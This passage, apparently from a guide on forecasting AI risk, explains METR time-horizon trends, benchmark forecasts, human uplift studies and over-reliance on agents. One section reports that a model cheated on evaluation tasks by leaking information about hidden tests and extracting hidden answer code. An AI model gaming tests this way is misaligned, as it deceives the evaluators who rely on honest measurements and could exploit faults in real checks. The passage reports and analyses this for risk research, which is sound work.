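The 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Over two and a half months, the doubling times in the table give horizons of about 6.5, 7.5 and 9 hours. All three lie inside the interval, so the new measurement could not show which trend was right. Cotra changed her mind more because of the individual tasks the model had solved, and because agents had written a web browser and a C compiler.

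### From release dates to benchmark scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) predicted scores on particular benchmarks in two steps. It used a model's release date to predict a measure of general ability, then used that measure to predict the score.

rating = a + b × release date

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + n × rating))

The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. It uses the Elo system, as in chess, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The rating has no ceiling, while a benchmark score stops at 100%, and many models have a rating but have never been run on a given benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to the best models of their time, because they wanted to predict the best future models. They fitted the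 S-shaped curve to all the models.

They checked the method by backtesting, which means using only earlier data to forecast events that have already happened. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted the equations to the oldest group and predicted the second group's scores on six benchmarks, then used the first two groups to predict the third, and the first three to predict the fourth. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the date. Using a summary of scores on other benchmarks as the intermediate measure lowered the error to 8.2 points, but they chose the ratings because these were available for almost every leading model.

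The backtest was easier than the real forecast. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, and none of its six benchmarks tested agents. For the forecast, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in a simple scaffold on two agent benchmarks and took results for a third from METR. The "low-elicitation" forecast used only the simple scaffold, and the "high-elicitation" one also used the best published agents.

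| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Date for a high mark (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (security challenges) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

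The SWE-Bench Verified forecast is the easiest to check because developers publish a score with nearly every release. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 6 points below the high forecast for January. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, where every model runs in the same minimal scaffold, the model scored about 74%, roughly 20 points above the low forecast. The Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts are harder to check because published results differ in the tasks they include and the number of attempts they allow.

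Pimpale and colleagues expected a 33-point gap between a simple agent and the best one, but the actual gap was much smaller. They had warned that their data came almost entirely from before reasoning models, which might make even their high forecast too cautious. Reasoning models then improved simple agents far more than they had predicted. This fits the finding that scaffolds matter less on tasks that models can mostly solve unaided. The assumption about elicitation also shifted the forecast date by nearly two years. With the simple scaffold, they forecast a score of 90% on SWE-Bench Verified in January 2028 instead of March 2026.

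### Models that are already released or stolen

These projections track new models, each tested with the scaffolds available at the time. But a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what other people will be able to do with that same model two years later, after tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning methods have improved. The same question arises if someone steals the weights.

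In a 2024 write-up for SaferAI, an organisation working on quantitative risk assessment, Eli and Joel started from the survey by Davidson and colleagues and looked for a trend in compute-equivalent gain over time. In principle, such a trend would let a forecaster treat an old model as though its training compute had grown.

Eli and Joel obtained only very rough estimates and concluded that the data were insufficient. One difficulty was that nobody knew how well enhancements combine. If three enhancements each give a fivefold gain, the total gain is 125-fold if their effects multiply, but it may stay close to fivefold if all three correct the same mistakes. Published studies mostly measured enhancements one at a time. They also used general tests of knowledge, maths or programming, and the average gain on such tests may not predict the gain on a dangerous task. Eli and Joel therefore called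 for experiments that test enhancements in combination and on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities.

The most direct experiment would be to retest one old model every year with the best tools then available. That is hard with models that companies host themselves. METR could re-estimate only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier data, partly because developers had withdrawn some and others needed a substantially different scaffold. Open-weight models stay available, and the forecast also matters most for them. The forecast would also have to allow for progress in new models, since stronger models wrote better scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini than it wrote for itself.

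### Few long tasks and wide intervals

METR's larger set has 31 tasks that take a person 8 hours or more, but METR timed people on only 5 of them. The lengths of the rest are estimates. If those estimates are consistently too long or too short, the horizons of the newest models will be wrong in the same direction, and the recent doubling time will also be wrong.

The projection's starting point is itself uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. After a year, the lower figure would grow to about 9 hours if the horizon doubled every 7 months, and the upper figure to about 84 hours if it doubled every 4.3 months. A main contributor to METR's original study writes in a METR note that Opus 4.5's true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

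METR's estimate of how fast agents' time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in task times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a steady trend, such an error moves a predicted date by log₂ 2.3, or 1.2 doubling times, which is about five months at the rate since 2023. A forecast of when agents will reach a given horizon can therefore still be roughly right if the horizons are badly measured, provided the trend continues. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled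 people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

Projecting when agents will be highly reliable is even harder than projecting when they will succeed half the time. A treasurer would not let an agent that fails half the time pay a village hall's bills, and some tasks need a success rate above 98% before automating them is worthwhile, according to a METR author. Measuring a 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time, would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length. That is more than METR has in total, and nearly all of them would have to be free of faults.

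### An agent that cheats on the test

Saturation, when the best models solve nearly everything in a test, made these problems worse in 2026. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) reported an attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the ReAct scaffold. In one task, it submitted intermediate solutions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

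The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Each rule has a plausible defence. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have done the task honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. Discarding the runs avoids that guess, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This is a reasonable way to assess one model, but an assessment that relies on the trend cannot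 also be used to test it.

The cheating matters to a risk forecast in its own right, because an agent that exploits a fault in a test may also exploit one in a company's payment checks. A single ability score does not show this risk. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so the rate in real use may differ from the rate in tests.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

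METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and most can be scored automatically. They suit someone new to the project, such as a contractor who has just started. Most jobs depend on earlier conversations and knowledge of the workplace. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their success rate also dropped substantially when graders judged the whole work instead of running automatic tests.

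Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. A METR researcher reports similar horizons for maths and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, because models perceived screens poorly. The same researcher put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about 2 minutes. Follow-up work found similar exponential growth in several fields, so a forecaster can use the same formula for each but has to measure each field's starting point separately.

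In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could, under human direction, carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave figures for work without human help. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They did well at checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. The 46% figure puts the 50% horizon for unaided research work at roughly two or three hours, while the best models were already past the range of METR's tests.

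### When the pace changes

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time can change when developers change how they build models. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability clearly sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. Developers train these models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths and programming, and Epoch AI cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. A forecaster who applies the recent, faster trend to legal negotiation, for example, is assuming that this training method also works there.

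Progress could also accelerate because AI systems help build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to the company's internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate.

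Small changes in the assumed rate of acceleration have very large effects on the forecast. If the next doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, all future doublings would fit into 4.3/(1 − 0.9), or 43 months, and the horizon would grow without limit in less than four years. If each took 95% as long, this would take 86 months. One argument for expecting something like this eventually is that an AI system that could do everything people can would have no finite horizon. But the data give little indication of how fast the doubling time will shrink. A METR author notes that changing this one parameter can move a well-known forecasting model's date for the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

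### What forecasters use now

By February 2026 METR (2026) had concluded that it needed much longer tasks, and in April Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. Longer tasks are expensive to build, and they may also measure something different. Cotra points out that one person has to debug a failing program more or less in a single sitting, while a project of several months can usually be split into pieces that different people can do. If agents can manage the pieces and keep good records, reliably completing tasks that take a person 80 hours might be enough for much larger projects. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a project well is also a long task. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to do it.

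Many forecasters now use a composite score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can keep rising after any single benchmark is saturated. Some forecasters use models that have both an index score and a time horizon to convert one into the other. They can then estimate time horizons for models that METR's tasks can no longer measure.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such conversions with companies' internal data. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the conversion gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam matched the models being compared, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown far more slowly since June than the extrapolations predicted.

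The size of the gap depends heavily on the 80% standard. Some tasks in real work may be impossible for anyone, and if more than a fifth are, no agent can reach 80%. At 50%, OpenAI's agents managed tasks that take hours rather than minutes. Even so, the comparison is strong evidence against treating a converted horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to an agent. The internal figures are the better starting point for forecasting harms that require messy, unaided work, though the benchmark trend may be a better guide to harms an agent could pursue through well-defined steps with quick feedback, such as finding software flaws.

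METR has tried to cover both kinds of work in its newest measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents evidence on public models' ability to contribute to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, staff rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Ratings like these can show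 whether models are improving, but they don't yet give a doubling time for the formula.

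## Measuring how much people gain from working with AI

Time horizons describe what an agent can do alone, but in many risk forecasts the model only advises a person, who then does the work. The forecaster then needs an estimate of uplift, which is how much the person gains from using the model compared with the best alternative. That estimate usually comes from an uplift study.

### How an uplift study works

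Suppose researchers want to know whether the tariff agent helps village-hall treasurers. They recruit 100 treasurers, give them all the same bills and randomly choose 50 to use the agent. The other 50 form the control group and may use price-comparison websites and a spreadsheet, but no AI. An assessor who doesn't know who had the agent then checks each answer. If 35 of the treasurers with the agent choose the cheapest tariff and 20 of those without it do, the uplift is 30 percentage points. The researchers assign the agent at random because treasurers who choose to use one may already be better with computers.

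*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run such studies on language models about the choices involved. Deciding what the control group could use was a common difficulty. Some studies allow only a basic internet search, while others allow human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion long before they had AI assistants, so "without AI" never means without tools. An uplift figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report what the control group could use.

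Study participants often stand in for the people researchers want to learn about. Researchers who study misuse can't recruit real attackers, so they recruit students or professionals, whose motives and persistence differ from those of attackers. Cost also leads researchers in harmless fields to use substitutes. For example, one interviewee who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

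In uplift studies, participants do a safe task that needs some of the same skills as the harmful act. The result applies to the harmful act only if the same obstacles stop people in both. Each study also covers only one route to the harm, so finding no uplift there doesn't rule out uplift on another. Even a large uplift on the safe task isn't enough to estimate the probability of harm, which also depends on who would try and what else would stop them.

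### Two biology studies with different results

The AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Each protocol was scored for feasibility on a 10-point scale, where a score below 5 meant something essential was missing. Laboratory work on a selection of protocols supported the scale. People who used leading AI models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol than people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

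An odds ratio of 4.7 means that the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, were 4.7 times as high with AI. If 10% of people succeed without AI, their odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 0.522, which convert back to a chance of 0.522/1.522, or about 34%. People are then about 3.4 times as likely to succeed with AI, not 4.7 times. The same odds ratio can give a very different increase if the success rate without AI is higher or lower.

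| Success rate without AI | With AI, at an odds ratio of 4.7 | Range for ratios of 2.8 to 7.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 2.8% to 7.4% |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% |

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested physical work in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks without human guidance. The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and mixed the two groups' samples before assessing them.

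Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. AI users also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

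The two studies are compatible partly because writing a plan differs from carrying it out. Suppose a job requires both a sound plan and the skill to carry it out. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 54%, an odds ratio of 4.7, and the chance of carrying out a sound plan stays at 10%, overall success rises from 2% to 5.4%. In a trial with 77 people in each group, that means one or two successes without AI and about four with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also found a large gain when all the work took place on a computer. Their novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone.

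The laboratory trial also had little power to detect an effect. Its designers planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But its results are evidence against a much larger effect. If AI had raised the odds of finishing the core tasks by 4.7 times, about 19 people in the AI group should have succeeded, and only four did.

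*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the participants' chats and notebooks for one task and found that the weak result was due partly to wrong advice from the models, not only to a lack of manual skill. The task began with a planning step on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). It may be lower, because people with a bad plan might have failed at the manual part anyway. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

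### Developers who thought they were faster

Experienced programmers are a useful contrast to novices, because they can recognise bad advice. METR's trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, involved 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed the jobs they intended to do, and a virtual coin toss decided for each job whether they could use AI. Most of those who used it chose a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR then calculated:

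change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed they had saved 20%. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but the developers would believe it had taken 1 hour 36 minutes. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. A forecaster who had relied on a survey would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

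Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and a larger share prompting the model, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They already knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were also large, averaging more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not apply to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

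In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in a February 2026 update, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Trial and participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 of the original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
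| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

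Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI would cut two of them to half an hour each and make no difference to the other eight, reducing the total from 20 hours to 17, a saving of 15%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the estimated saving will be biased down from 15% to zero.

Agents also made time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was no longer clear how to count the hours spent on one task. The update makes the 19% slowdown a poor guide to current tools but doesn't give a reliable figure to replace it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) overstates this evidence when it says the data suggest a "material acceleration", since the update calls the same data very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown.

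METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, gave participants eight hours of active work to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure compares two models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

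Other researchers infer uplift from what a company produces. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. Others at METR disagree. The assumption that code is worth as much as before is doubtful, since *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites records from 22,000 developers at many companies showing that bugs and review time grew several times faster than individual output.

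METR assessed Anthropic as a whole, so its method didn't depend on timing tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration in the company's progress to help from AI. But the estimated acceleration falls from about twice the previous pace to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. This method captures work that a trial would miss, but it has no control group, so it depends on judgement about what would have happened without AI.

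### When the AI does better alone

A person with AI can do better than the same person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose a treasurer picks the cheapest tariff 60% of the time, an AI agent picks it 80% of the time, and the two together pick it 75% of the time. The treasurer has gained 15 percentage points, but would have gained 20 by following the agent every time. Researchers call the gain over the person alone "augmentation", and use "synergy" only when the pair does better than either would alone.

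In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of earlier experiments, 106 of them according to MIT Sloan, their business school. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Most of the experiments used older systems that classified or predicted rather than generating text.

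Two years later, the same three researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents search for studies and extract the data, and covered 420 papers. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, which means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. Teams again did worse than the better of person and AI, by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so there is much less evidence on synergy than on augmentation.

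The result varied greatly between experiments. People gained more from AI when it was better than they were at the task. Teams also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments may explain this. Their analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so few of the experiments can have used the strongest models of 2026.

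Some recent work does find synergy. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. People answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own, and working with GPT-4o helped them even on questions that the model couldn't solve by itself. GPT-4o was far better than a small Llama model when each worked alone, but most of that gap disappeared when each worked with a person. Differences between models' test scores may therefore greatly overstate the differences in what their users achieve.

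Medical diagnosis is another exception. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups that combined doctors and AI models did better than doctors or models alone. Doctors and models tended to make different errors, so combining their answers cancelled out some of the errors. This advantage will shrink if models stop making the errors that doctors catch.

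The biology study by Zhang and colleagues fits the more common pattern. Novices with AI beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores, yet models working alone often beat the novices using them. For a risk forecast, this means that people in a trial may have done worse than the model would have alone. If so, the same model could produce better results once users learn when to rely on it or an agent takes over more of the work. Researchers can check this by testing the AI alone on the same task, but most studies in the 2026 meta-analysis did not do so.

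### Common errors in reading the results

Many uplift studies are very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists an Anthropic laboratory study with 8 participants and another pilot with 10. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 had 100 participants and found at most a mild effect. In the smallest studies, finding "no evidence of uplift" is weak evidence that there is none. If nobody in a group of four succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

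As an alternative to larger samples, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should give up formal tests of whether uplift occurred and instead describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour. A forecaster still needs an estimate of the size of the effect, but the argument has some force, because the chats and notebooks showed where Hong and colleagues' participants had gone wrong and the success rates did not.

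The participants in a trial may also differ from the people a forecast is about. Novices who have never used AI may gain little from it until they learn how to use it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never gave the models a picture. METR's trial had the opposite problem, because the most enthusiastic users stayed away. An average can also hide a few very capable users, who may matter most to a forecast of misuse.

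Models change faster than researchers can test them. A senior researcher on the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that the trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that companies released four leading models while it was running. Hong and colleagues gave participants some of these models as they appeared, so their result is for a mixture of models. A company can also change a model without announcing it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began to refuse more requests partway through the planning of a study.

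Learning can raise uplift even if the model stays the same, but people can get better at using AI without getting better at the work itself. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of 573 consultants ChatGPT for data-science tasks outside their expertise. Those with ChatGPT scored higher, but the researchers found no sign that they could answer technical questions better once it was gone. Gains of this kind depend on continued access to AI.

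The control group's tools also change over time. As search engines and office software add AI, comparisons with "the internet" measure a shrinking difference, even though people's absolute ability may be rising. Paskov and colleagues report one expert's worry that a series of such studies could miss a large overall increase because each shows only a small step.

### Carrying a result forward to a newer system

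An old trial can show what limited people and how often they succeeded without AI, but it can't measure the uplift from a new model. A forecaster can update the trial's results in six steps.

1. Record the success rate in each group and the interval around the difference, as well as any ratio.
2. Find the steps at which people failed, and test the newer model on those steps with the questions that participants really asked.
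3. Run a small trial in which people use either the old model or the new one on the same task, as METR did with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.
4. Allow for what users will have learned by the forecast date and for any tools or scaffolds they may add.
5. Decide what people without the new system would be using on that date, which may be an older AI model.
6. Give a range, and state when a new full trial should replace it.

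For example, in the task that Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed, 12 of the 77 people in the AI group (16%) finished. Suppose tests show that a newer model would give a workable plan to 54 of the 60 people who reached the planning step, instead of 29. If 41% of those 54 then succeed at the manual part, 22 people finish, or 29% of the group. If the 25 extra people are less skilled and succeed only half as often, about 17 finish, or 22%. The forecast for this task would therefore be 22% to 29%, which doesn't account for better-trained users or for models that also help with the manual work. It would not apply to the core sequence of three tasks, because people could still fail at either of the other two.

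A forecast of the worst case needs a wider range. Hong and colleagues say their results may not suit that purpose, or estimates of what happens when people build further tools around the models. The trial's senior author proposes running full trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on each model in between. That schedule depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards if a trial shows more uplift than expected. A company can't do this after releasing an open-weight model, so before the release the forecaster has to allow for better users and better tools.

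## Anticipating the harms of delegation and dependence

People who find an AI system useful keep using it and tend to delegate more to it. Uplift studies don't capture this because they end when participants hand in their work. Growing delegation can cause harm even when no user is malicious. A treasurer may approve a payment without reading it, or forget how to do the accounts. When many people and organisations do the same, they create structural risk, which is harm that comes from how a whole industry or society uses AI and that nobody can trace to one bad act. Forecasters study these mechanisms separately because each has its own warning signs.

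### Approval without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, but some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment shows that experts are susceptible, but not how often they are misled in ordinary practice, because real systems make far fewer errors and no patient's care depended on the answers.

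People can also rely too much on a system when it flags nothing. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Training may not prevent over-reliance. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

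For agents, the equivalent is a person who approves each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the product's permission requests. That figure proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

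The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and might have been more careful if there had been. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the study measured the chance that human review stops a bad action, which is what a forecaster most needs to know about it. Any organisation can track this chance by planting harmless errors. The village hall's software supplier, for example, could occasionally add a fake invoice to the treasurer's queue. The number of questions users are asked may matter too, since they rejected 39% of Claude's overall plans but only 3% of its individual requests.

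### Wider permissions as trust grows

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much freedom people gave the company's agents in late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, though the interruption rate doesn't show whether people step in at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow or doing too much.

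The longest stretches of unattended work, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and habits had changed, as well as the models' abilities. A forecaster therefore can't use agents' time horizons alone to predict how much freedom they will have.

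Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement.

The tools that developers publish give an earlier signal. *How are AI agents used* (Stein, 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute and Oxford, covers 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or act on the world, for instance by editing files or sending money. Human checkers agreed with 81% of its decisions. Over the 16 months, action tools'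 share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%.

The number of servers (packages of tools) that could make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of tools grew 36-fold in the same period, so payment tools may only have kept pace with the rest. The AI Security Institute concludes that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as asset transfers. Stein's counts support this only in part, because a download doesn't show that an agent used the tool, and the data exclude companies' private tools.

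### Counting the errors that nobody reviews

Suppose a group of village halls shares one treasurer and one agent, which pays bills, answers booking requests and updates the accounts. If the agent takes N actions a month, makes an error in a share e of them, and the treasurer reviews a share r, then:

unreviewed errors = N × e × (1 − r)

The table covers the halls over three years. All the figures are invented except the treasurer's chance of noticing an error, which starts and ends at the rates from Anthropic's test.

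| Each month | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Errors | 20 | 60 | 160 |
| Share of actions reviewed | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| **Unreviewed errors** | **4** | **24** | **96** |
| Chance of noticing a reviewed error | 17% | 10% | 5% |
| Errors caught | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Errors that get through | 17.3 | 56.4 | 156.8 |

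The agent has become twice as accurate, yet unreviewed errors have risen 24-fold. To keep them at four a month in the third year, the agent would have to make no more than one error in 2,400 actions. The treasurer now does 6,400 reviews a month, up from 800, which may be why each one gets less attention.

The treasurer catches about three errors a month throughout. A committee that tracked only this number would not notice that the number of uncaught errors had risen ninefold. Reviewing every action would hardly help, because with a 5% chance of noticing each error, the treasurer would still miss 152 of the 160. Reviewing fewer actions carefully would be better. If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, the treasurer would have 128 a month to check, provided the software can identify them correctly.

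### Losing the skill to take over

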